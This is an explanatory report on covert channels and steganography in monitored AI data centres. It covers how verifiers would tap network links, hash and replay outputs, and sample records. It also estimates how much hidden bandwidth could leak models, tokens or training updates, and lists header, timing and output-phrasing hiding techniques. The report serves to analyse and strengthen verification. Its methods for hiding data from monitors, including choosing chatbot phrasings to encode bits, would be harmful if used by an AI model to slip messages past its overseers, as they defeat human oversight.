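# Covert Network Channels and Steganography in Monitored AI Data Centres

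## What is a covert channel, and how would an AI data centre be monitored?

A covert channel is a way of sending information that a system's agreed monitoring does not account for. Steganography is the closely related practice of hiding a message inside data that looks ordinary, such as a photograph, a letter or internet traffic. Computer scientists have studied both for about fifty years. They now matter for AI because governments may one day agree to limit how they train and use AI systems, and each would want evidence that the others are complying. One proposal is to monitor every network cable that enters or leaves an AI data centre, but this fails if the operator can hide information in traffic that looks normal.

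### The confinement problem

The term comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which imagines a customer running someone else's program on private data on a shared computer. The operating system can stop the program from opening files the customer has not shared, but it is harder to stop it from passing on data it is allowed to read. Lampson named this the confinement problem. A leak usually leaves the customer with no sign that it happened, unlike a faulty computation, which produces wrong answers.

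Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are straightforward, such as writing the data into a file for the program's owner to collect or encoding it in the bill for the service. Others are less obvious. If the system refuses to let one program write to a file while another reads it, the leaking program can signal a one or a zero by holding a file open or leaving it closed, and the owner's program can read the signal by trying to open the same file. The leaking program can also switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, causing slowdowns that another program on the machine can detect. This signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that as long as the effect is not zero, a suitable code makes the signal reliable and only reduces its speed.

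Lampson used "covert" only for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine, and classed the bill as a legitimate channel open to misuse. *Hidden and Uncontrolled* (2014) recounts how the US Department of Defense later widened the term to any communication that breaks policy. The wider meaning suits an international agreement better, because the parties care much more about what the rules allow than about what a designer intended.

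Lampson's remedies still shape the field. Isolating the program completely works but is impractical. In the alternative he called masking, the customer specifies in advance what goes into each channel, including the bill and the program's timing, and the operating system enforces those values, slowing the program down if necessary. Because enforcement can take substantial resources, a customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to limit how much each channel carries. For instance, a fixed format for bills reduces the leak through billing to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes far more work.

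### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, introduced the subject's standard example in 1983 and published it in 1984. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through letters that the warden's agents carry and the warden reads. The warden allows the letters in the hope of planting a forgery, but stops them if they look suspicious. The prisoners therefore need to hide the plan in letters that seem innocent. They might do this by varying the spacing between the lines.

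The problem of covert channels has its roots in arms control. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to work out what else the other's equipment might secretly transmit. The danger lay partly in the extra data that authenticates a message by showing who sent it. According to Simmons, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, a sender with r bits of authentication can divert k of them to a hidden message, which leaves the open message unchanged but with k fewer bits to authenticate it. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden message is as hard as breaking the cipher.

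In a monitored data centre, the operator plays both prisoners, because it has machines inside the building and colleagues outside. The monitoring equipment is the warden. A passive warden only reads messages and raises an alarm, while an active warden also alters them. Anderson's example of an active warden is a wartime postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

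How well rewriting works depends on how closely the hidden data is tied to the ordinary content. Anderson argues that if the two can be separated cleanly, a warden who understands the format as well as the prisoners do can replace the hidden data with noise. In a photograph, where the message sits in the fine grain of the image, the warden can add only as much noise as the picture tolerates, which slows the channel but may not stop it.

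### Headers, timing and payload

Networks carry data in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds delivery information, and a payload, which holds the content. A sender can hide data in the header fields, in the timing and order of the packets, or in the payload.

*A Pattern-based Survey and Categorization of Network Covert Channel Techniques* (Wendzel, Zander and colleagues, 2014) reviews 109 techniques developed by researchers between 1987 and 2013. It groups them into 11 patterns, four of which cover about 70% of the techniques. A defender can therefore block a whole pattern at once instead of dealing with each technique separately. Channels that hide data in packet headers are easy to use because networks normally deliver the chosen fields unaltered, so the hidden data arrives without errors. Most of them are also easy to find and remove. Channels that use the gaps between packets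 are always noisy because congestion also changes those gaps, but they are harder to detect and eliminate.

The survey covers headers and timing but not payloads, so its short list of patterns can't be used to judge how many ways there are to hide data in a video or a chatbot's answer. The boundaries between the classes are also drawn for convenience. *Hidden and Uncontrolled* includes altered packet sizes and deliberately introduced errors among the known techniques, and neither fits neatly into one class.

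### What an agreement would require

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow two terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The prover is the company or government that must show it follows the rules. The verifier is the government body or third party that checks the prover's claims.

The rules are still hypothetical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a cap on the computing power used to train a single model as a working example. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists other possible rules. Developers would have to report every model during and after training. They could run only approved models, even inside the company, and could not use any model for certain purposes, such as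 covert influence campaigns.

According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because the model and the hardware are exactly what the prover declared. Totals such as the number of operations, or the share of computing time spent on training, would not reveal it. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each piece of work. As a worst case, Cankaya also assumes that each party is a government working with all its companies, that the prover wants to break the rules without being detected, and that the verifier wants to steal the prover's models and code. A check therefore cannot simply give the verifier a copy of the traffic.

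Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks:

- confirm that the prover did the work it declared;
- confirm that this work obeys the rules;
- confirm that known data centres do no undeclared work;
- confirm that there are no hidden data centres.

They propose six layers of evidence for these tasks, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. Security features inside the AI chips could sign a log of what the chips compute. Network taps, which copy or intercept the traffic on a link, could collect data to compare with the declared work. Analogue sensors could measure power draw and similar signals. The remaining layers, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

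Taps are one layer of six. They help monitor declared work, and undeclared work in known buildings, but are no use against a data centre that nobody knows about. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the chip, tap and sensor layers until research advances substantially. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but their strength depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

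### Why monitor the external links

Traffic between a data centre and the outside world is called north-south, or external, traffic, while traffic among the machines inside is called east-west, or internal, traffic. The taps that Baker and colleagues describe mainly sample internal traffic, such as data passing between servers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, instead tap traffic at the boundary, with a gateway on every link to the outside.

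Monitoring at the boundary has practical advantages. All outside communication has to pass through it, provided that guards and inspections rule out any other route. The owner can add the gateway to an existing building without replacing any AI chips. The external traffic also includes the prompts and answers that many of the rules cover. Internal links mostly carry tensors, the large arrays of numbers that chips exchange during a calculation, which mean little on their own. These links also run at far higher rates, and delays on them hurt performance. Limiting the external bandwidth can also restrict what the chips are used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to one another and an external link with enough bandwidth for text but too little for the updates that a distributed training run must exchange.

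A tap at the boundary is meant to stop the results of a secret job from getting out, but it does not directly stop the job from running inside. For answering users' requests, Cankaya thinks the boundary could enclose as few as several hundred chips. A large training run may need a boundary around the whole cluster, or else taps on the internal links.

### One request, from cable to replay

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request reaches the data centre encrypted, and a front-end server decrypts it before it enters the gateway. The gateway overwrites header fields, evens out packet timing and computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the payload. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash, so it commits the prover to the exact content without revealing it. In Cankaya's version, the tap hashes groups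 of packets from a mixed stream that also contains file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' traffic, without singling out this request. The chatbot's answer leaves by the same route, and the tap hashes that too.

Only the hashes go to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything on that link, and the prover recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving. Designing such a device so that both rivals accept it is a separate problem. Both parties record arrival times themselves, because a timestamp from the tap could hide data in its last digits. The prover stores the plaintext, or keeps the means to regenerate it, and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to each request or file.

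Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to account for them. The prover sends the matching plaintext to a secure facility, which Cankaya places inside the prover's site and seals off from the network. Computers that each party trusts recompute the hashes and reassemble the request. They then replay the work by running the declared model on the same input with the same settings and comparing the result with the recorded answer. Other software screens the request and answer for breaches of the rules. If every check passes, the facility releases little more than the list of hashes it has checked.

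The prover fails the check outright if plaintext is missing or does not match its hash. A replay that gives a different answer is more ambiguous. The prover may have lied about the model or the settings, but the cause may also be a technical fault or the AI chips, which do not always reproduce a calculation to the last digit. If the two parties' computers get different results from the check, no verdict leaves the facility and an investigation begins.

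All of this is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues write that their gateway needs empirical validation, and Cankaya presents the working paper as a draft for experts to correct. The two documents share a lead author, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be. The wider field is small but active. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

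### How many checks are enough

The verifier cannot replay everything and does not need to. Suppose the prover has misreported a fraction p of its records. A single random check misses the problem with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Cankaya and colleagues give an example with p at 0.1%. The chance that 3,200 checks all miss is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.04, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching the prover. That chance is the same for a million records as for a trillion, because it doesn't depend on the total number of records. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/p checks.

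In the formula, the chance of detection depends on the rate of cheating, so 3,200 checks would almost certainly miss a prover that misreports one record in a billion. The formula also holds only if checking a bad record always exposes it. If replay recognises only one bad record in ten, the rate of detectable cheating falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the chance of detection drops from 96% to about 27%. If replay cannot recognise the violation at all, the chance is zero however many records the verifier samples.

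### What a hash leaves open

That last case is the main difficulty. A hash can confirm what the prover sent, but not whether the prover could have sent something else.

Suppose a sentence in the chatbot's answer has eight equally natural phrasings, and the operator has agreed with an outside accomplice which number each phrasing stands for. The choice of phrasing then carries three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. More generally, a free choice among N plausible values carries up to log₂ N bits. The tap hashes the sentence as sent, and the plaintext that the prover later produces matches that hash, even though the sentence carried three hidden bits out of the data centre. A free field is any value that the sender may choose and the verifier can neither predict nor recompute.

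Some network values, such as the number that starts a connection, must be hard to guess, or an attacker could hijack the connection. The verifier therefore cannot require every field to be predictable, and an honest random number looks the same as an encrypted secret. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the gateway overwrites such header fields with random numbers that both parties help generate, so the prover cannot choose them. This is close to Lampson's masking. The gateway cannot overwrite payloads with noise, so the design relies on replay there. Replay removes the sender's freedom only as far as it reproduces the original answer exactly.

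Even so, Cankaya and colleagues expect some channels to remain in the timing and order of packets, in the models' outputs and in faked equipment failures, with the outputs by far the largest. They do not try to limit what a sender could hide in incoming prompts, and they leave it to the rules to restrict outgoing data that nobody can recompute, such as chip temperatures. They think blocking every bit is probably futile, so they turn to Lampson's less demanding option of limiting how much leaks.

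### The covert adversary

A verifier with imperfect checks can still deter a prover that fears exposure. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, formalises this idea. Cryptographers had mostly designed either for participants who follow the protocol while trying to learn more than they should, or for participants who will do anything. Defences against the second kind tend to be slow and resource-intensive. Aumann and Lindell define a covert adversary that falls between the two. It is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, which they think describes much of business, politics and diplomacy.

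The guarantee rests on a number ε between 0 and 1, called the deterrence factor. An attempt to cheat may succeed, but it must be detected with probability at least ε. In the basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it, which gives ε = 1/2. Using ten copies raises ε to 9/10 with moderate extra overhead.

Cankaya applies the model to treaties, where cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection times the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain. The penalty must be slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 96%, and more than ten times the gain if it is 10%. Detection also becomes more likely over time, because a covert cheat has to stay hidden on every occasion, whereas an attacker in ordinary computer security needs to succeed only once. A prover that misreports one record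 in 100,000 has only about a 3% chance of being caught by 3,200 checks in a day, but a 96% chance after 100 such days.

The argument is sound, but a data centre fits the model imperfectly. Aumann and Lindell require that the protocol accuse only a party that has cheated. In a data centre, faulty checking software or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray can also cause a mismatch, so a cheat can blame a malfunction. Cankaya proposes measuring the normal rate of false alarms beforehand and agreeing on a procedure that ends in a finding of either error or malice. A prover could also rehearse its methods in secret on a copy of the monitoring equipment, though it would still have to defeat every layer of the real system on every attempt. Finally, the risk of being caught does not deter a state that has already decided to abandon the agreement.

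Free fields, whose values the sender can choose, are a more basic problem for deterrence. If a message hidden in one passes the hash check, the replay and the screening, those checks put the sender at no risk, and a larger penalty does not make them a stronger deterrent. The verifier then has to remove the sender's choice of values, limit how much data those choices can carry, or hope that another layer, perhaps a whistleblower, exposes the scheme.

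## How much hidden bandwidth would defeat an agreement?

Limiting hidden data means choosing how many hidden bits per second the verifier can tolerate. Zero would be safest, but ordinary traffic is too large and varied to rule out all hidden data. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, sends about 600 Gbit/s to the outside world when it answers users at full capacity. Most of that is formatting around the words. A site half as large would send about 300 Gbit/s, so keeping hidden data there below 5 kbit/s would mean limiting it to less than one bit in every 60 million sent.

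Some covert channels also depend on features that honest users need. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a database in which an unclassified program sends updates to a secret one. The sender needs an acknowledgement to know that each update arrived. But the secret program can vary the delay before it acknowledges, and so send a message back to the unclassified program. Removing the acknowledgement closes the channel, but then updates can go missing without anyone noticing. Moskowitz and Kang hypothesize that many practical high-security systems can never eliminate covert channels completely.

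The third reason is cost. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the hidden routes that avoid the network cables. It proposes tolerating a few kbit/s, because defences then become much cheaper and simpler. It estimates that the materials for these defences would cost under 1% of the price of the cluster, but this is a forecast based on three weeks of research, and nobody has built the system.

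### What fits through a small channel

Whether a few thousand bits per second is tolerable depends on what the operator wants to move. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 70 GB at one byte per parameter, or 560 billion bits. At 5,000 bits per second, sending the model would take about three and a half years.

| What the operator moves | Size | 100 bit/s | 5 kbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 40 Mbit/s |
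|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | 1 bit | 0.01 seconds | under 1 ms | under 1 ms | under 1 ms |
| Page of text | 3 kB | 4 minutes | 5 seconds | 0.02 seconds | under 1 ms |
| Small model update | 100 MB | 3 months | 2 days | 13 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 70 GB | 177 years | 3.5 years | 6.5 days | 4 hours |
| Large model | 1 TB | 2,500 years | 51 years | 3 months | 2.3 days |

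The 100 bit/s column matches Cankaya's guess at what might remain after good defences on the network links. MIRI uses 5 kbit/s as its example, and 40 Mbit/s is within the range of estimates for how much data could be hidden in a large cluster's outputs. The page is 3,000 characters long. The small update represents a set of add-on weights that adapts an existing model to a new task. The times assume a perfect channel and no compression.

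A ceiling of a few kbit/s therefore protects whole models well, small updates poorly and text hardly at all. The ceiling also has to apply to the whole building. MIRI's example defence encloses racks in groups of eight, with 576 GPUs per group, so a 100,000-GPU cluster has about 174 groups. If each group could leak 5 kbit/s to the outside, the total would be about 870 kbit/s, and the operator could export the 70-billion-parameter model in about a week by splitting it among the groups.

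### Smuggling out a thousandth of the output

Cankaya approaches the question from the other end and asks how much hidden bandwidth a useful violation would need. The example is a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 100 million tokens per second at full capacity. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Suppose the operator wants to smuggle out 0.1% of them, or 100,000 tokens per second. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, which takes 16 to 32 bits to write down:

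100,000 tokens/s × 16 to 32 bits = 1.6 to 3.2 Mbit/s

For 0.01% of the output, the requirement falls to 160–320 kbit/s. The residual channel of about 100 bit/s would still be more than a thousand times too slow.

The assumed output of 1,000 tokens per second per GPU is plausible. Cankaya gets about 1,500 by scaling up figures that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its own servers. Text is predictable, so an operator could compress it to fewer than 16 bits per token. The 0.1% assumption is weaker, and Cankaya calls the threat model "somewhat arbitrary".

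At 16 to 32 bits per token, a 5 kbit/s channel carries between 13 and 27 million tokens a day. That is at most about 0.0003% of the cluster's output, but it is as much text as well over a hundred novels. Even 100 bit/s is enough for a few novels a day. MIRI describes a few kbit/s as "borderline useless" for secretly running models across sites, which is reasonable if the operator wants to serve many users. That assessment is much less reassuring if the agreement forbids a particular use, such as planning cyberattacks, and a small team needs only a few thousand good answers.

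### Could a few kilobits per second support hidden training?

MIRI is firmer about training, saying that a few kbit/s is useless when several sites train one model and regularly synchronise their copies. Testing this requires an estimate of how much data the sites must exchange.

In the standard method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. After every step, the sites exchange and average their gradients, which are lists of proposed adjustments with one number per parameter. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per number, each site sends 140 GB per step.

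DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites share and average their total changes. If they synchronise every 500 steps, the traffic falls 500-fold. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times, which also lowers peak traffic. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes the need for the sites to keep pace with one another. A central program merges the updates that have arrived and skips sites that are late. Google designed this to cope with broken chips, but it would also make an unreliable hidden link less of an obstacle.

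The sites can also compress what they send. In Google's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error measure by only 0.09%, but cutting it to 2 bits raised the error by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%. Other methods can compress updates further. They store whatever the compression left out and add it to the next update, so the errors do not build up. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the developers of Covenant-72B used such a method to compress their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

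Rahman, at MIRI, used these results to simulate an operator that evades a training limit by spreading the work across many small sites. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips and an ordinary 100 Mbit/s internet connection. The operator has up to two years. Two sites, with $1.6 million of hardware, are enough to exceed 10²⁴ operations, the limit in one proposed treaty. With 101 sites and $91 million, the operator matches the computation used to train GPT-4, though at only 26% efficiency. The model would also be weaker than that total suggests, because small sites lack the memory for a model of the ideal size. Rahman estimates that a training run with a model of the ideal size could match its quality with about 37% of the computation.

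These results show that distributed training is a serious problem at 100 Mbit/s, which is 20,000 times the proposed ceiling. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which is aimed at home internet connections, assumes links of roughly 50 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s and reports training at 100 and 200 Mbit/s.

A rough formula shows what happens at lower rates. If a model has N parameters at b bits each, the sites compress updates by a factor c, and they synchronise every H steps of T seconds, then each site must send

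R = bN / (cHT)

bits per second. Take a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, Rahman's default compression of 150, steps of 10 seconds and synchronisation every 500 steps. The result is about 1.5 Mbit/s, which is 300 times more than a 5 kbit/s channel can carry. At 5 kbit/s, one update takes 17 days to send, so the sites could synchronise only about 42 times in two years. At 100 bit/s, a single update takes more than two years.

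MIRI's claim therefore holds for large models trained in this way, by a factor of a few hundred. This margin disappears at higher data rates. The sites could synchronise every 750 steps at 1 Mbit/s, and every 19 steps at 40 Mbit/s, as they do in several of Rahman's simulations.

The margin could also shrink as the methods improve. Better compression would reduce it directly, and sites might learn to work alone for much longer. Rahman's simulation uses a formula in which the loss from working alone grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps between synchronisations. For a model with 250 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 9% at 50 steps and 20% at 10,000. But Rahman's cheapest configurations synchronise every 3 to 19 steps, so the formula is weak evidence about sites that work alone for 17 days, or roughly 150,000 steps.

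The claim also has little bearing on other kinds of training. Developers often improve a finished model by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that work is ordinary text generation, and Rahman considers it easier to spread over several sites. Developers can also train a small set of add-on weights, which a 5 kbit/s channel could carry in about two days. A training job that fits inside one monitored site needs no outside link while it runs. Cankaya expects that a single rack of Nvidia's planned 576-GPU system could train what now counts as a leading model. The ceiling would then make the model hard to export, but the operator could keep it inside and export its answers.

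A ceiling on monitored sites also doesn't affect small unmonitored clusters, which can communicate over the ordinary internet. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists possible responses: capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, and relying on intelligence agencies. It warns that a competent adversary might defeat the internet providers' checks.

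### Capping all traffic

Instead of searching for hidden data, a verifier could limit all traffic, honest or not, between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart's proposal for small groups of chips is based on this idea. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested it on a small scale in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them during training and inference (running a finished model).

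Ordinary training of two small language models generated an average of 2 to 3 GB/s of traffic between the servers, while answering text requests generated about 10 kB/s. Image generation reached 700 kB/s in bursts, still below the 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose. The ordinary training run moved over 10 TB, which would take nearly four months at 1 MB/s.

They then tried to evade the limit by training an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo and synchronising every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each synchronisation still caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the alarm.

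That was an easy test. Unlike Streaming DiLoCo, the DiLoCo run did not spread its exchanges over time, and the report mentions no compression. An update for an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which takes over four hours to send at 1 MB/s. Compressed 150-fold, it takes less than two minutes. A limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s) stops ordinary training but may not stop the best low-communication methods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that advances in distributed training could defeat the limit, and that they have not analysed reinforcement learning or add-on weights. They also ran their monitor as software on the prover's own machines, a setup they describe as trivially easy to fool.

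The limit cannot go much lower without harming honest users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs running the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 need about 1.4 MB/s for their tokens alone, and loading a model onto the chips briefly takes far more. A cap on total traffic therefore cannot bring the hidden part down to a few kbit/s, so the verifier has to restrict what the permitted traffic can hide.

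### Thresholds from the Orange Book

Governments have set limits on hidden bandwidth before. In 1985 the US Department of Defense issued criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. The chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels* accepts that closing every channel can slow a system too much for its legitimate users, and it gives three figures:

- a channel above 100 bit/s is "high", and a computer that has one does not deserve to be called secure;
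- a channel below 1 bit/s is acceptable in most settings;
- the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bit/s.

The first figure was based on the speed of many computer terminals, about 100 bit/s, on the reasoning that a secure system should not leak data as fast as a common device normally prints. It therefore reflects 1980s equipment rather than the value of the secrets. A later US government guide to covert channels, reproduced in *The Rainbow Books*, acknowledges that no specific policy justified the thresholds of 1 and 0.1 bit/s. It recommends setting limits only after analysing the threat, and illustrates this with two cases.

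In one of the guide's examples, a computer processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each about 2 million bits. The guide considers a 10,000 bit/s channel tolerable here because it leaks only around 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and anyone who uses it for long is likely to be caught. In the other example, a computer handles 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. Even 0.1 bit/s reveals a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bit/s, at which leaking a key takes at least as long as the key stays in use. The two limits differ by a factor of five million.

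MIRI's ceiling of a few kbit/s is thousands of times higher than the rate the Orange Book found acceptable. The ceiling is defensible for protecting a 70 GB model, for the same reason as with the satellite images. The transfer takes years, so any check that can detect it has many chances to do so. A short secret is more comparable to the encryption key.

### Short answers

A more basic weakness of bandwidth limits is that a channel can leak a short message even if its long-run rate is zero. Moskowitz and Kang demonstrate this with an artificial channel that sends the first bit in one unit of time, the second in two, the third in four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate n / (2ⁿ − 1) falls towards zero as the message grows. The channel's capacity, meaning the rate it can sustain over the long run, is therefore zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error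 in 15 units. Moskowitz and Kang propose a "small message criterion", which also considers the message's length and how accurately it must arrive.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information escapes from systems that fail only if information keeps escaping at a high rate. An AI data centre can be either kind, depending on the rule being enforced. A ban on exporting models fails only if the leak is fast or lasts for years, while a ban on secret research can fail with one short message.

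No realistic bandwidth ceiling blocks short messages, so the verifier has to catch the computation that produces them. If the operator secretly uses thousands of chips for a month to find out which of two training methods works better, the answer is one bit. A 256-bit encryption key that the cluster has worked out takes less than three seconds to send at 100 bit/s. A page describing a new algorithm takes four minutes at that rate, under seven hours at 1 bit/s, and less than three days at 0.1 bit/s.

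## How can packet headers carry hidden data, and how are they cleaned?

A packet usually has several headers, one inside another. The outermost is for Ethernet, which moves data across a single cable or local network. The next is for IP, the Internet Protocol, which moves packets from one network to another. The third is usually for TCP, which delivers a stream of data complete and in order, or for UDP, which is simpler and does not guarantee delivery.

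A data centre sends so many packets that a few free bits in each add up quickly. As an upper bound, Cankaya and colleagues assume that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sends 200 million packets a second, each containing one token. If the operator could freely choose the 16-bit identification number in each IP header, that field would carry 3.2 Gbit/s, enough to export a 70 GB model in about three minutes. Even with 100 tokens in each packet, it would carry 32 Mbit/s, thousands of times more than the few kbit/s that MIRI proposes to tolerate.

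### Why headers have free fields

Some fields have no current use. TCP reserves a few bits for future features, and IP has eight "type of service" bits that once told routers how to prioritise a packet. *Embedding Covert Channels into TCP/IP* (Murdoch and Lewis, 2005) reports that almost all operating systems set these eight bits to zero by default. Other space is padding, which brings a packet or header up to a required length. The receiver discards padding, so its content doesn't affect the connection.

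Some header values, such as the starting sequence number of a TCP connection, have to be hard to guess. Others depend on conditions that only the sender can see. For instance, each TCP packet includes a receive window, which is the number of additional bytes the sender has room to receive. This number changes with the sender's workload, so an outside observer cannot tell what it should be.

### Ethernet padding

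An Ethernet frame, which is a packet with its Ethernet header, must be at least 64 bytes long. Network equipment should pad shorter frames with zeros, but in 2003 two security researchers reported that some equipment padded them with leftover data from the computer's memory. To check whether this still happened, Jankowski, Mazurczyk and Szczypiorski (2011), in *PadSteg*, captured about 37 million frames at Warsaw University of Technology over five days in March 2010. About 22% of the frames had padding, and in about 22% of those the padding contained something other than zeros. These improperly padded frames came from about 15% of the machines on the network.

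A sender can disguise hidden data as this kind of leak. A short frame has room for up to 45 bytes, but a machine that sent too many badly padded frames would stand out. Jankowski and colleagues estimated from traffic counts that a sender could hide about 32 bit/s while producing no more of these frames than an average faulty machine. Most of that data would go in the six bytes of padding on TCP acknowledgements, the short packets that confirm receipt. Their prototype used only one minor protocol and sent about 2.3 bit/s between two virtual machines.

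Routers discard the Ethernet header and its padding, so data hidden there gets no further than the next router. This is a serious obstacle for an ordinary spy, but the operator of a data centre may own the router on the far side of the gateway and could read the data there. The gateway can close the channel with almost no overhead by setting all padding to zero.

### IP, TCP and UDP

When a router splits a large packet into fragments, the receiver uses the IP identification number to work out which fragments belong together. A sender can hide data in that number, in the flag that forbids fragmentation, or in the choice of where to split the packet. Murdoch and Lewis consider the last two methods easy to detect, because the flag's normal setting is predictable and many networks rarely fragment packets.

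TCP numbers every byte of data. Each side picks a 32-bit initial sequence number when the connection opens and counts up from there. A data centre can therefore send 32 hidden bits on every new connection, even one opened by an outside user. Some other TCP fields can carry hidden data in every packet. In tests reported in *NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen, 2020), the receive window carried 16 hidden bits per packet. A machine could hide another 11 bits per packet by acknowledging slightly less data than it had received.

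TCP and UDP headers also contain port numbers, which identify the program or conversation a packet belongs to. In UDP, the ports are almost the only fields a sender can choose freely, because the other two, length and checksum, depend on the rest of the packet.

Cankaya and colleagues give two examples of how much ports can carry. In the first, an outside client opens 1,000 connections a second to the data centre, using one source port to signal a zero and another to signal a one:

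1 bit × 1,000 connections/s = 1,000 bit/s = 125 bytes/s, or about 10 MB a day

This data travels into the data centre. In the second example, the data centre opens the connection, perhaps to download training data, and picks a source port between 32768 and 60999. That range contains 28,232 ports:

log₂ 28,232 ≈ 14.8 bits per connection

At 1,000 connections a second, this channel would carry 14.8 kbit/s out of the building, about three times MIRI's example ceiling of 5 kbit/s. A 70 GB model would take about 14 months to export. A data centre that mainly answers requests would open far fewer connections itself, but the initial sequence numbers would still carry 32 kbit/s if outside users opened 1,000 connections a second.

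### Newer protocols and routing messages

IPv6, the newer version of IP, has no identification number in its basic header, but other fields can hold hidden data. Jankowski and colleagues cite research that found room for up to 256 bytes per packet in IPv6 padding. Data could also be hidden in the header's 20-bit label for grouping related packets, or in the last 64 bits of the sender's address, which a machine can often choose for itself.

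QUIC, a protocol that runs on top of UDP and carries a large share of web traffic, encrypts parts of its header but leaves the connection ID visible. Each side chooses the IDs that the other must use, and an ID can be up to 20 bytes long, so it can carry hidden data. A gateway cannot overwrite the IDs, because QUIC's encryption also protects the header against changes and the receiver would reject the packet. One solution is to end QUIC connections at a front-end server outside the gateway and use a protocol that the gateway can rewrite from there on.

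Routers also send one another messages about available routes. Jomantas (2025), in *Research of methods for covert channel communication identification*, calculates that 16 unused bits in one routing protocol, RIP, could carry 0.53 bit/s at default settings, enough to leak a 24-character password in six minutes. Jomantas also built a channel in another routing protocol, IS-IS, which a gateway that cleaned only IP traffic would miss because IS-IS messages do not travel inside IP packets. The simplest remedy is to fix the routes in advance and block routing messages at the boundary.

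### Detection catches careless senders

Murdoch and Lewis studied what a passive warden could detect in packet headers. They found patterns in the seemingly random fields where several earlier programs hid data. In OpenBSD, for example, one bit of the initial sequence number is always zero. A program that writes encrypted data into the whole field sets that bit to one about half the time, so its chance of escaping notice halves with each connection. The Linux versions they examined added the current time in microseconds to a scrambled secret number. A warden can subtract the time and look for the patterns that remain.

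With 14 such tests, a passive warden could detect all three hiding programs examined. One of them, Nushu, encrypted its data but was still detectable because the result lacked the structure of the numbers that Linux generates.

Murdoch and Lewis then designed a method that reproduces this structure. On Linux, it can hide data in up to 24 of the 32 bits. A warden without the secret key would have to break the underlying cryptography to distinguish the result from genuine traffic.

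Jomantas later trained machine-learning detectors that worked very well in the laboratory, but warns that real networks would require much more varied data and systematic retraining. Li and Song (2026), in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*, tested existing detectors for channels that use packet size and timing. They found them unreliable across different kinds of traffic, in some cases because they often raised false alarms on honest connections.

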